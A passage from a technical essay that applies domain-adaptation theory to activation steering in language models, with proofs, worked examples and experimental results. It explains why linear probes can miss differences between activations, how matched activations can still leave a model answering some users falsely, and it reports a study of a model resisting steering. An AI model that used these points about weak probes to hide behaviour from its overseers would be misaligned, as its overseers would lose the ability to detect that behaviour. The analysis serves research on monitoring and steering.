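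If the best possible domain classifier is 55% accurate on an equal number of examples from each domain, the total variation distance is 0.1, and the joint error in the worked case is still at least 0.3. This lower bound can fall to zero only if some domain classifier can reach 70% accuracy using the features.

The 70% figure also follows from the answers. Someone who knows the right answer to each question can guess "source" for every "yes" and "target" for every "no", and be right on 50% of the source and 90% of the target, which averages to 70%. So features that determine the right answer must also reveal something about the domain. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, study this tradeoff between predicting the answer and hiding the domain, measured in bits. In the worked case, features that determine the answer reveal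 at least 0.147 bits about the domain, which equals the divergence above.

In the extreme case, a model should refuse every source prompt and answer every target prompt. If the features match exactly, the model refuses the same share r of both sets, so it is wrong on 1 − r of the source prompts and r of the target prompts. These error rates add up to exactly 1 for every readout, whereas Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound of only ½. If a developer makes the activations on harmful prompts indistinguishable from those on harmless ones, the later layers have no information they can use to refuse only the harmful prompts.

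At the other extreme, the floor is zero when the right answers are equally common in both domains. This is the case in the ally-and-rival game if both flag values are equally common for each speaker, yet matching the distributions left every answer to the rival wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their number-line example, where the floor is 0 and the joint error is 1. A floor of zero doesn't mean that matching is safe, because the bound identifies only one cause of failure.

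Errors can also exceed the floor because of how the inputs are distributed. Many papers on label shift assume that the inputs *within* each class have the same distribution in both domains, as in the hospital example. Under a single map g, the features within each class then also have the same distribution in both domains. With two classes, the overall feature distributions mix the same two class distributions in different proportions, so they can be equal only if the two class distributions are equal. The features then contain no information about the answer. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) also concludes that the classifier loses all ability to discriminate. In the worked case, the best joint error would be 0.6, which a classifier reaches by always predicting "no".

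### What happened in experiments

Wu and colleagues ran the closest test of the theory, using synthetic data. Each domain has one cluster of points per label, and the source and target clusters for the same label overlap slightly. The source labels are split 50/50 and the target labels 10/90, so the gap is 0.4, as in the worked case. With exact matching and no source errors, target accuracy can't exceed 60%. DANN reached 59.1% on average, while a classifier trained on the source alone reached 89.4%. When the target labels were balanced too, DANN scored above 99%.

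They then used two handwritten-digit datasets, MNIST and USPS, and removed half of the digit classes from the target. DANN did worse than source-only training in three of the four tests. With MNIST as the source and only the digits 5 to 9 in the target, DANN reached 28.2%, compared with 59.5% for source-only training. When the target included all ten digits, DANN did better than source-only training in both directions.

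Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four source-target pairs drawn from MNIST, USPS and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and tracked accuracy during training. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while source accuracy kept rising. A developer who used source accuracy to decide when to stop would therefore train too long.

The decline is consistent with the lower bound, but wrongly matched classes could also have contributed, particularly because the gap in label frequencies between MNIST and USPS is fairly small. To test a larger gap, Zhao and colleagues removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and kept all of USPS as the target. In a second test, they kept only zeros and ones in both datasets and removed 70% of the MNIST zeros. The decline became more pronounced in both tests, as the theory predicts.

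The floor matters less when a model already makes many mistakes. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They then trained the features against a classifier for gender, as DANN does with the domain. At a moderate setting, the gap between men and women in how often the network predicted a high income fell from 0.189 to 0.032, while the joint error rose only from 0.275 to 0.295. With a gap of 0.032, the floor is 0.165, well below the network's original joint error. A setting ten times stronger barely reduced the gap further, to 0.028, but raised the joint error to 0.360.

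### Did the features lose the answer?

When matching lowers target accuracy, the features may have lost the information about the answer, or they may still contain it but the classifier uses it incorrectly. Johansson and colleagues ran a test that helps distinguish these cases. They used all of MNIST as the source and removed one digit class after another from the target, which was either MNIST or MNIST-M, the version with photographic backgrounds. When the target was MNIST, the source covered everything in it, so a classifier trained on the source alone should do well.

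DANN did steadily worse on MNIST as more classes were removed. On MNIST-M it helped when few classes were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than source-only training. A new classifier fitted to DANN's frozen features using target labels did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labeled target data.

Most of the information about the digits was therefore still in the features, and the source-trained classifier was mapping those features to the wrong digits. Suppose the target has no zeros but its features match the source's exactly. Some other target digits must land where the source has its zeros, and the source-trained classifier labels them as zeros. A new classifier can learn that this region contains, say, sevens in the target.

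This result is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to the *sum* of one classifier's errors in the two domains. Johansson and colleagues scored the new classifier only on the target, and a classifier that labels the region as sevens would misclassify the source zeros.

### Matching within each class

Exact matching causes these errors because it forces the overall mix of features to be the same even though the mix of answers differs. A natural fix is to match "yes" cases with "yes" cases and "no" cases with "no" cases. Under the resulting condition, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues call generalized label shift, the features of cases with each answer y have the same distribution in the source and the target. The condition applies to the features, so the original inputs in a class may look quite different, as photographs and drawings of the same object do.

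Under this condition, a classifier has the same error rate on each class in both domains. Its overall error in a domain is an average of its class error rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The joint error is therefore at most twice the highest class error rate on the source, which the learner can measure.

In the ally-and-rival game, the experimenter knows the flag and can match within each class directly. In unsupervised adaptation the target labels are missing, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues use a substitute. They give each source example the weight

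w_y = (frequency of y in the target) / (frequency of y in the source),

and match the target features to the *weighted* source features. In the worked case, each source "yes" counts 0.2 times and each source "no" counts 1.8 times. The weighted source then has the same 10/90 mix as the target, and the lower bound no longer forces any errors.

The learner must estimate these weights without target labels. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of each class in the source and labels 18% of target examples "yes". If its error rates on each class are the same in the target, 10% of target examples must truly be "yes", because 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations.

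The reasoning is partly circular, though, because it assumes that the error rates on each class carry over to the target. Generalized label shift guarantees this, but the weights are meant to bring about generalized label shift in the first place. The paper proves that once the source error is zero and the weighted features match, the estimation step returns whatever weights the learner is already using, even if they are wrong. This happens with the failed DANN solution, where all weights are 1, the source error is zero, and the features match exactly, so the estimated weights are also 1.

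Even with the correct weights, matching the weighted mix doesn't guarantee a match within each class. The paper shows that it does if the feature space divides into one region per class and each class stays in its own region in both domains. This condition rules out mix-ups like the slide along the number line. Half of each domain there has label 1, so the correct weights are all 1, reweighting changes nothing, and every target answer remains wrong.

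Reweighting nonetheless worked well in experiments. Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 adaptation tasks from random subsets of the MNIST and USPS classes. Reweighted DANN beat ordinary DANN on all 100, and its advantage tended to grow with the divergence between the label distributions. In another test, they kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the digit classes. Ordinary DANN reached 83.2% accuracy on the target, and reweighting with estimated weights added 9.3 points.

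They also applied the true weights to one part of the training objective at a time. Reweighting only the label loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, but reweighting only the domain classifier's loss raised it to 94.4%. This is good evidence that most of the damage came from matching the wrong mix, not from the imbalance in the source training data. All these scores are the best target accuracy reached at any point in training, which a developer couldn't identify without target labels.

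### Matching where features occur

Another repair is to match only the supports of the two distributions, meaning the sets of values that can occur, however rarely, and to let the frequencies differ. Suppose that in both domains every "yes" case lies at point A and every "no" case at point B, but the source is split 50/50 between the points and the target 10/90. The supports are identical and one rule classifies every case correctly, yet a domain classifier can still reach 70% accuracy. A method that matches supports would leave this solution alone, while one that must reduce the domain classifier to chance would destroy it.

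Wu and colleagues limit how much more common any feature value may be in the target than in the source. They require

(target density at z) / (source density at z) ≤ 1 + β for every z.

Exact matching means β = 0. The worked case needs β of at least 0.8, because "no" is 1.8 times as common in the target. In the synthetic test with the same gap, most versions of this method reached over 99% accuracy with β = 2, but one averaged 66% and varied widely between runs. Choosing β also takes guesswork, because the label gap is unknown during training.

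*Adversarial Support Alignment* (Tong, Garipov and colleagues, 2022) aligns the supports of the source and target features without matching their densities. Its measure adds the average distance from source features to the target support and the average distance from target features to the source support. The measure is zero when each domain's features lie within the other's support, even if their frequencies differ.

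Neither condition prevents target "yes" cases from landing on source "no" cases. The slide matches the supports and still reverses every answer. Wu and colleagues therefore need further assumptions for their guarantee. In the simplest version, the target inputs fall into connected clusters, each with a single label, and every cluster overlaps the source. If g is continuous and keeps the source classes apart, it can't split a connected cluster between the two classes, so the overlap determines the label for the whole cluster. Their example is a source with small and medium-sized cats and dogs and a target with medium-sized and large ones. The guarantee does not apply if the two domains have no inputs in common, as on the number line.

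Nguyen and colleagues (AAAI 2025) combine the two repairs by matching supports within each class. They prove a bound on the target error that includes the distance between these class supports, a best joint error much like λ, and terms for how large the loss can get on each class's support. The method assumes that the joint error and the loss terms are small. Since the learner has no target labels, the method uses the model's own predictions as provisional labels, which can reinforce early mistakes.

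They compared many methods under increasing label shift, which they created by drawing the target's class frequencies at random. The table gives the average accuracy per class for moving from USPS to MNIST and from synthetic images of objects to real ones (VisDA-2017).

| Method | Digits, no label shift | Digits, severe shift | Objects, no label shift | Objects, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
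| No adaptation | 73.9 | 73.8 | 55.6 | 55.1 |
| DANN with class rebalancing | 96.2 | 72.3 | 75.5 | 56.4 |
| DANN with estimated weights | 97.5 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 59.7 |
| Limited density ratio | 87.4 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 62.5 |
| Support matching | 94.1 | 84.7 | 66.4 | 60.1 |
| Support matching within classes | 98.0 | 88.3 | 74.3 | 63.2 |

Under severe shift, DANN lost nearly all its advantage over no adaptation, and on the digits it did slightly worse than no adaptation. Estimated weights helped little there, unlike in Tachet des Combes and colleagues' results, perhaps because the weights are hard to estimate when some classes become very rare. Plain support matching held up better on the digits, but without label shift it was about nine points behind DANN on the objects. When label frequencies are the same, differences in density help show which features belong together, and support matching discards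 that information.

Matching supports within classes did best under severe shift on both tasks, but it still scored about ten points lower on each than it did with no shift. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that a smaller distance between class supports always means better target accuracy, because their bound contains other terms that the learner cannot observe.

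## What does the theory guarantee for a language model?

Domain adaptation theorems are about classifiers, and the papers on domain adaptation and fairness don't translate them to language models. The translation in the table is an inference from those papers' results, as are the proofs and calculations that follow it, except where a source is named.

| In domain adaptation | In a language model |
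|---|---|
| Source and target | Prompts on which the model behaves well, and prompts on which it misbehaves |
| Feature map g | The layers before the cut, together with any edit to their output |
| Classifier h | The readout, meaning all layers after the cut |
| Right label | An acceptable reply to that prompt |
| Target error | How often the model misbehaves on the target prompts |
| Domain classifier | A probe that predicts which kind of prompt the model received |

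The learner in domain adaptation has no target labels, but a developer can often create them by reading and grading the model's replies. The theory matters most where nobody can grade the replies reliably.

### Fixed and adapting readouts

In DANN, the classifier h trains on the source features while g is still changing, so the two adjust to each other. Steering edits the activations but leaves h, the readout, frozen. The readout was trained on activations from ordinary prompts, and an edit can create activations that no prompt produces.

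The upper bound on target error holds for every h in the family, regardless of how h was obtained. In steering, the source error is low because the model already behaves well on the source prompts. But a low source error is evidence only of how h behaves in the region where source activations occur. If the edit moves the target activations outside that region, the uncovered target mass in Johansson and colleagues' bound is large.

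Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate the danger with a small network. It receives four numbers and answers "A" if any of its three hidden units is active. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the difference between the two averages to the class B activations turns them into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The averages now match, and the network answers "A" for both. For the first, however, it does so only because of its third hidden unit, which computes

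max(0, z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄).

This unit is 0 for all four natural activations and 0.5 for the edited one. The edit therefore produces the desired answer through a path that the network never uses to recognize class A.

Grant and colleagues then add a third answer, "C", and a signal for the context. On natural activations, the network never outputs "C" while the signal is below 1. On the edited activation, it switches from "A" to "C" once the signal passes 0.75. A developer who tested the edit only in contexts where the signal is below 0.75 would miss the switch. But unnatural activations can be harmless, for example if they differ from natural ones only in directions that don't affect the readout.

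*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that steering can fail when the vector overshoots or undershoots a "basin", a region where natural activations lie. In a test of steering between Chinese and other text, choosing a strength for each input that moved its activation into a neighboring basin worked better than using a single tuned strength for all inputs.

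Fine-tuning can change h as well as g, depending on the loss. A penalty on the output of layer 20 gives no gradient to layers 21 and above, because those layers don't affect that output. They adapt only if another part of the loss, such as a term on the model's replies, trains them. An adapting readout can learn to handle activations that a frozen one would mishandle. It can also learn to use small remaining differences between the activations for the two kinds of prompt, and so restore the behavior that matching had removed.

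Singh and colleagues tested their edits with both a newly trained readout and a frozen one. To reduce gender bias, they edited the activations of short biographies and trained a new classifier on them to predict each person's profession. To reduce toxic text, they edited GPT-2's last hidden activations and passed them to its original output layer. Only the first test resembles domain adaptation, so success there is weak evidence about what a frozen readout would do.

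### Equal states give equal frequencies

Matching does guarantee something for any readout, frozen or not. Call the two kinds of prompt A and B, and let P_A and P_B be the distributions of the state z that each produces. Suppose first that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. For any output y, let R_y be the set of states from which the readout produces y. Then

frequency of y on A = P_A(R_y) and frequency of y on B = P_B(R_y).

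If P_A and P_B are equal, these frequencies are equal for every output and every readout. If the total variation distance between P_A and P_B is e, the frequencies differ by at most e, because that distance is the largest difference between the probabilities P_A and P_B give to any set of states.

Language models usually sample their tokens, so the argument needs one more step. Let q(z) be the probability that the readout produces y from state z. The frequency of y is then the average of q(z). Because q(z) lies between 0 and 1, this average equals the probability that q(z) exceeds t, averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. The states with q(z) > t form a set, so at each threshold the probabilities for A and B differ by at most e. The frequencies of y for A and B therefore also differ by at most e.

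For example, if e is 0.1 and the model refuses 30% of the A prompts, it refuses between 20% and 40% of the B prompts. Zhao and Gordon derive this inequality for classifiers from the data-processing inequality.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of it by using the classifier's output to guess which group an input came from. For example, if a model refuses 70% of the A prompts and 40% of the B prompts, e must be at least 0.3. So if the model refuses one group more often than the other, its states must differ between the groups, even if a particular probe can't detect the difference.

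### Which prompt gets which answer?

Equal frequencies don't determine which prompt gets which output, so every answer to the rival could stay false after the distributions matched.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how common the right output is. Suppose the model should refuse a share p of each kind of prompt, where p is at most one half. If it makes no mistakes on A and the states match exactly, it also refuses a share p of the B prompts, but these may be the wrong ones. In the worst case, it answers every B prompt it should refuse and refuses an equal share that it should answer. The target error can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 2p. If p is 1%, the error is at most 2%, but if p is 50%, it can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

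If p is 0, only the frequency matters. Suppose no prompt calls for toxic text, and the model produces it in 0.1% of its replies to A. If e is 0.01, the model produces toxic text in at most 1.1% of its replies to B. This bound holds because toxicity here depends only on the reply, whereas whether an answer is false also depends on the prompt.

Matching within each class, as in generalized label shift, extends the guarantee to such cases. Madras and colleagues prove a version of this result, using an adversary that receives the right answer along with the features. This is practical in the ally-and-rival game, which has only two answers, but with open-ended questions nearly every prompt has its own right answer, so it amounts to matching prompt by prompt.

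Only equal activations within each pair guarantee that both prompts get the same output for every readout. No condition on the overall distributions guarantees this. For example, shuffling the activations among a thousand rival prompts leaves the distribution unchanged, but the model then gives each prompt another prompt's answer.

### How much of the state has to match?

The proof requires z to include everything that the output depends on. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for next-token prediction in a standard transformer design, the activations at all positions after any single layer are enough. They also transferred these activations between prompts in models with up to 4 billion parameters. At every layer, the transferred activations reproduced the original predictions exactly.

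A whole reply depends on more than that, because later tokens can still get information about the unedited prompt from the layers below the edit. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains, each layer stores vectors called keys and values for every token it has processed, and each new token attends to all of them. The guarantee therefore covers the whole reply only if z includes the stored keys and values of every layer. The prompts must also have the same distribution of lengths, because the number of stored positions is part of the state.

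Most steering edits change much less than this. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues note in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) that activation steering typically edits a single layer and often has to repeat the edit for each new token. Their alternative changes the stored keys and values in all layers, but only at one token position. The keys and values at the other positions still come from the original prompt.

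A model can return to its original prompt even while steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain various topics, such as how to calculate probabilities, while they steered it at layer 33 toward an unrelated concept, such as body positions. In 3.8% of replies, the model interrupted itself and then gave a better answer to the original question. It never did this in 7,892 trials without steering. The question was therefore still available to the model after the edit. The lower layers may not have been responsible, though, because adding a vector leaves much of the prompt's information in layer 33 as well.

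Steering methods also match only some features of the distributions. Singh and colleagues match the averages and sometimes also the covariances, which describe how the coordinates vary together. In the toxicity test, they fitted the edit to the last tokens of complete sentences but applied it at every step of generation. They suggest that this difference may be why some other methods reduced toxicity more than theirs did.

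An edit also has to be applied to the right prompts. In the biography test, Singh and colleagues used a small network to predict gender from the activations, with 96.8% accuracy, and edited the activations it assigned to one gender. If a similar detector missed 3% of the rival prompts, the total variation distance could be as high as 0.03 even with a perfect edit on the other 97%. A match on the prompts used to fit an edit also may not hold for new prompts, especially if the edit was fitted on only a few dozen.

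Taken literally, the premise almost never holds. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and random initial weights, and covers training by gradient descent. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations by working from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation.

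If A and B share no prompts, they also share no states. The total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, so the guarantee allows any difference in frequencies. Fine-tuning can bring two activations very close together, but it almost surely won't make them equal. The model is like an invertible map in Johansson and colleagues' bound. Copying activations from one prompt to another avoids this problem by making the copied states exactly equal.

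Activations that are close but not identical still limit the difference in behavior if the readout changes gradually. Suppose the A activations can be paired with the B activations so that the average distance within a pair is δ, and that moving z by one unit never changes q(z) by more than L. Then the frequencies of y differ by at most L × δ. But L can be large in a network with many layers, so a small δ doesn't by itself guarantee similar behavior.

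### Four points that a linear probe can't separate

Another way to get a useful guarantee is to consider only some readouts and test for the differences they could use. A small example shows how much the choice of test matters. In this example, each kind of prompt produces two states equally often.

| Prompts | States | Average | Product of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 for both |
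| B | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 for both |

The best logistic probe for these states is a constant guess. A logistic probe gives each state z a score w·z + b, and its loss is a convex function of that score. Since both sets average (0, 0), the average score in each is b. The average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average, so setting w to zero, which gives every state the score b, can't increase the loss.

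Yet a readout that multiplies the coordinates separates A from B perfectly. A single MLP layer can do the same by computing

|z₁ + z₂| − |z₁ − z₂|,

which is 2 on A and −2 on B. Four hidden units are enough, because |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u). A model with this readout could refuse every A prompt and answer every B prompt while the probe did no better than chance.

Even a linear rule can beat the logistic probe here with a hand-set threshold. The rule "A if z₁ + z₂ is above 1" gets three of the four states right, missing only (−1, −1). Logistic regression doesn't produce this rule because weights in that direction also make the probe confidently wrong about (−1, −1), which raises the loss more than the gain on (1, 1) lowers it.

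Suppose we instead require every linear threshold rule to output "A" equally often on both sets. Every half-space must then have the same probability under P_A and P_B, so w·z has the same distribution under both for any weights w. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, P_A and P_B must then be equal. Exact agreement on every half-space therefore guarantees that any readout, including a nonlinear one, gives each output equally often on both sets.

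Approximate agreement guarantees much less. Suppose each state has 101 coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and all such states are equally common. The coordinates multiply to 1 in A states and to −1 in B states. The best linear threshold rule then distinguishes A from B with only about 54% accuracy, although multiplying the coordinates distinguishes them every time.

Placing the cut at the end of the network doesn't fully solve the problem. The readout is then a linear map followed by a choice among tokens, but Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that this readout can distinguish groups that a linear probe can't. Their example also has one group of points in each quadrant. If four tokens have the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the highest-scoring token reveals the quadrant, and therefore whether the state belongs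 to A or B.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the output can't leak the set in this way when there are only two possible outputs. Their theorem requires that probes with a hard threshold also fail to beat a constant guess. The four points don't meet this condition, since one such probe gets three of them right.

More generally, suppose a family of tests includes one that checks whether the readout produces y from a given state. Then the frequencies of y on A and B differ by at most the largest difference between A and B on any test in the family. The bound doesn't apply if the family lacks that test, so matching constrains only readouts that are no more complex than the tests used to measure it. In a language model, the readout may consist of dozens of layers, so a linear probe is a very weak test.

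A better test would be to copy the later layers, replace their output with a single score, and train the copy to distinguish A from B. Even if the copy distinguished them poorly, the result would not be conclusive, because training may not find the best weights. Madras and colleagues similarly warn that a weak adversary leads a data owner to underestimate how unfair a classifier trained on the data could be.

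## How do steering methods match activations, and how much do they match?

The most common steering method makes only the averages of two sets of activations equal. This is a weak match, but it prevents any linear probe trained on the edited activations in the usual way from telling the two sets apart. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal averages are both necessary and sufficient for this.

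### Equal averages silence linear probes

A concept such as toxicity divides inputs into classes. Guardedness means that no linear predictor of the class from the activations has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. According to the theorem, this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation.

The four-point example already contained the argument for one direction: if the averages are equal, setting the weights w to zero can't increase the loss. For the other direction, start from the best constant guess and ask whether a small change in w could help. Suppose a share p of inputs are toxic, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations on toxic and harmless inputs. For the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to w at this starting point is

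p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁).

If the averages μ₀ and μ₁ differ, the gradient isn't zero, and moving w slightly in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ gives a probe with a lower loss than the constant guess.

Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to design LEACE, an edit that makes the averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible. Write δ for μ₁ − μ₀, μ for the average over all inputs and Σ for their covariance matrix. With two classes and an invertible Σ, the formula reduces to

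r(z) = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures how toxic z is according to a particular linear classifier, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ. Afterwards this classifier gives every input the same score. LEACE uses the same formula for both classes, so it can be applied without knowing an input's class.

Later nonlinear layers may still use a concept that linear probes can't detect. The LEACE paper justifies linear erasure in deep networks with evidence that these networks often encode features linearly. It also proposes applying LEACE at every layer in turn.

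### The smallest edit is the ordinary steering vector

Someone who wants less toxic text has no reason to change the harmless activations, so Singh and colleagues looked for the smallest edit to the toxic activations alone that makes their mean equal the harmless mean. They proved that this edit adds μ₀ − μ₁ to each toxic activation, where μ₀ is the harmless mean and μ₁ is the toxic mean.

The edit has to move the average activation by μ₀ − μ₁. The mean squared length of the individual movements is never less than the squared length of their average, and the two are equal only if all the movements are the same. Adding μ₀ − μ₁ to every activation therefore gives the smallest mean squared movement.

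This push is the ordinary steering vector. It makes the two averages equal, and a linear probe fails when they are equal. If a developer adds the vector to the toxic activations and trains a new logistic probe on the result, the probe has to fail, whatever the later layers do with those activations. Its failure is therefore no evidence that the steering worked.

Two common practices prevent this equality. Many steering methods add the vector to every activation, including the harmless ones, so both averages move together and a new probe can still tell the groups apart. Developers also often multiply the vector by a strength greater than 1. At strength 3, the toxic average passes the original harmless average and lands twice the original distance beyond it. A new probe could easily distinguish these steered activations from natural harmless ones, even if the original probe did not flag them.

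### Matching the spread

Matching the average of two sets of activations does not necessarily match their spread (standard deviation). Suppose that, in one coordinate, the source activations are 1 and 3 and the target activations are −2 and 2, with both values in each set equally common. The source has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, while the target has a mean of 0 and a spread of 2.

| Edit | 1 goes to | 3 goes to | Mean | Spread | Average squared movement |
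|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: z − 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Shift and stretch: 2z − 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Shift, stretch and flip: 4 − 2z | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |

After the shift, a logistic probe does no better than a constant guess, but the rule "target if |z| is above 1.5" is always right. A readout that triggers refusal whenever z is below −1.5 would do so for half of the target prompts and none of the steered source prompts. If a later layer computes |z|, a linear probe there would detect the difference, because |z| averages 1 for the steered source prompts and 2 for the target prompts.

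The last two edits both match the distribution exactly, but they send each source activation to opposite places. Optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the activations as little as possible in total, gives the edit without the flip. Using it amounts to assuming that nearby activations mean the same thing.

That assumption is wrong in the two-number version of the ally-and-rival game. The shortest move takes each rival activation to the ally activation directly below it, which belongs to the opposite flag. The squared distance is 1, compared with 5 for the correct pairing, so a perfect optimal transport map would leave every answer to the rival false.

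Singh and colleagues extend the shift and stretch to many coordinates with a method called MiMiC. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the source activations, and μ′ and Σ′ those of the target. MiMiC replaces each source activation z with

μ′ + W(z − μ), where W = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ′ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2).

With one coordinate, W is the target spread divided by the source spread, which is 2 in the example. In general, MiMiC matches the mean and spread of every coordinate and the correlation between every pair. If both distributions are Gaussian, this makes them identical, and MiMiC is the optimal transport map. Otherwise, they can still differ in more complicated ways. In the earlier example with 101 coordinates of 1 or −1, the two groups already have the same means and covariances, so MiMiC would change nothing.

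*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to update facts in a model. The source activations come from prompts about an outdated fact, and the target activations come from the same prompts with added text that makes the model give the new answer. The prompts therefore come in pairs, but the formula uses only the means and covariances, so it doesn't guarantee that each source activation is mapped to its paired target.

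### What matching the spread changed

Singh and colleagues compared the shift with MiMiC in their biography test. For each of 28 professions, they measured how much more often the newly trained classifier identified it correctly for one gender than the other. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Difference of means | MiMiC |
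|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.133 (79.5%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

The difference of means nearly halved the gap in GPT-2 but cut it by only 9% in BERT and 3% in Llama 2. One likely reason is that the edit equalizes the averages over all men and all women, while the gap compares men and women *within* a profession. If more women than men are nurses, equalizing the overall averages will generally leave male and female nurses with different averages.

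MiMiC reduced the gap by 40% to 58% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. It also stopped biographies from clustering by gender. About 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbors shared its gender, which is the chance level in this dataset.

In another test, a classifier judged whether tweets were positive or negative. Singh and colleagues varied how often tweets in African-American English were positive while keeping half of all tweets positive. Without an edit, a larger imbalance between the dialects made the classifier more biased. Both edits removed this effect about equally well.

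The drop in accuracy depended on the imbalance. When half of the tweets in each dialect were positive, the edit reduced accuracy only from 75.9% to 75.1%. When 95% of the tweets in African-American English were positive, accuracy after the edit was 63.5%. Label shift would explain a drop like this. If the test tweets had the same imbalance, the lower bound on joint error implies that exactly matched features would have allowed at most 55% accuracy.

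In the toxicity test, Singh and colleagues kept the readout frozen and edited an activation only if it was closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one. GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and an automatic classifier scored their toxicity. The most toxic continuation for each prompt scored 0.39 on average without edits, 0.33 with the difference of means, and 0.29 with MiMiC.

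MiMiC changed behavior more than the difference of means did, but it also reduced fluency more. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the difference of means and to 30.7 with MiMiC. Because the comparison doesn't hold fluency fixed, a larger shift along the difference of means might have changed behavior as much as MiMiC did.

### Matching one coordinate at a time

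Each Gemma-2-2B activation has 2,304 numbers, so their covariance matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred sentences. Linear-AcT, the method in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoids this problem by treating each coordinate separately.

For each coordinate, Linear-AcT sorts the source values and the target values. It pairs the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on, then fits a straight line to these pairs. If a and b are the sorted source and target values after subtracting their means, the slope of the line is

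(sum of a × b) / (sum of a²).

In the one-coordinate example, a takes the values −1 and 1, b takes the values −2 and 2, and the slope is 4/2 = 2. The paper's formula has the sum of b² in the denominator, which would give ½ here, but a least-squares fit requires the sum of a². Linear-AcT fits the first layer, runs the model with that edit in place, and then fits the next layer.

Linear-AcT matches each coordinate's mean and, approximately, its spread, but not how the coordinates vary together. It would leave the four-point example unchanged, because each coordinate on its own already has the same distribution in both groups.

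The paper also tests Mean-AcT, which only shifts each coordinate. On 1,000 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, 4.17% of Gemma-2-2B's continuations were toxic without steering, 0.54% with Mean-AcT and 0.56% with Linear-AcT. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 5.80%, 1.38% and 1.35%. Matching the spread as well, as Linear-AcT does, made no clear difference to toxicity, even though many coordinates in Gemma have different spreads on toxic and non-toxic sentences.

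On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, Linear-AcT raised accuracy slightly more than Mean-AcT did. Gemma's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 25.1% with Mean-AcT and to 26.0% with Linear-AcT. Llama's rose from 25.5% to 32.9% with Mean-AcT and to 33.2% with Linear-AcT.

Matching the spread had its clearest effect on the best steering strength. When the goal was to make Gemma write about a given concept, Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, which applies the fitted map in full, while Mean-AcT worked best at about 2.5. Matching the spread therefore seems to make it easier to choose a strength in advance.

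### Training all layers together

Linear-AcT fits each layer's edit without accounting for its effect on later layers. LinEAS, a method from Rodríguez and colleagues that needs only 32 sentences of each kind, trains the edits in all layers at once. For every coordinate in every edited layer, it sorts the steered source values and the target values separately, then takes the mean squared difference between the two sorted lists. Gradient descent reduces the sum of these differences. The edits still only scale and shift each coordinate, so correlations between coordinates remain unconstrained.

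The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, first on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which the previous comparison also used, and then on a harder set.

| Model | No steering | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3.0 / 23.1 | 1.5 / 13.9 | 1.1 / 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.0 / 13.4 | 1.6 / 7.8 | 0.7 / 4.0 |
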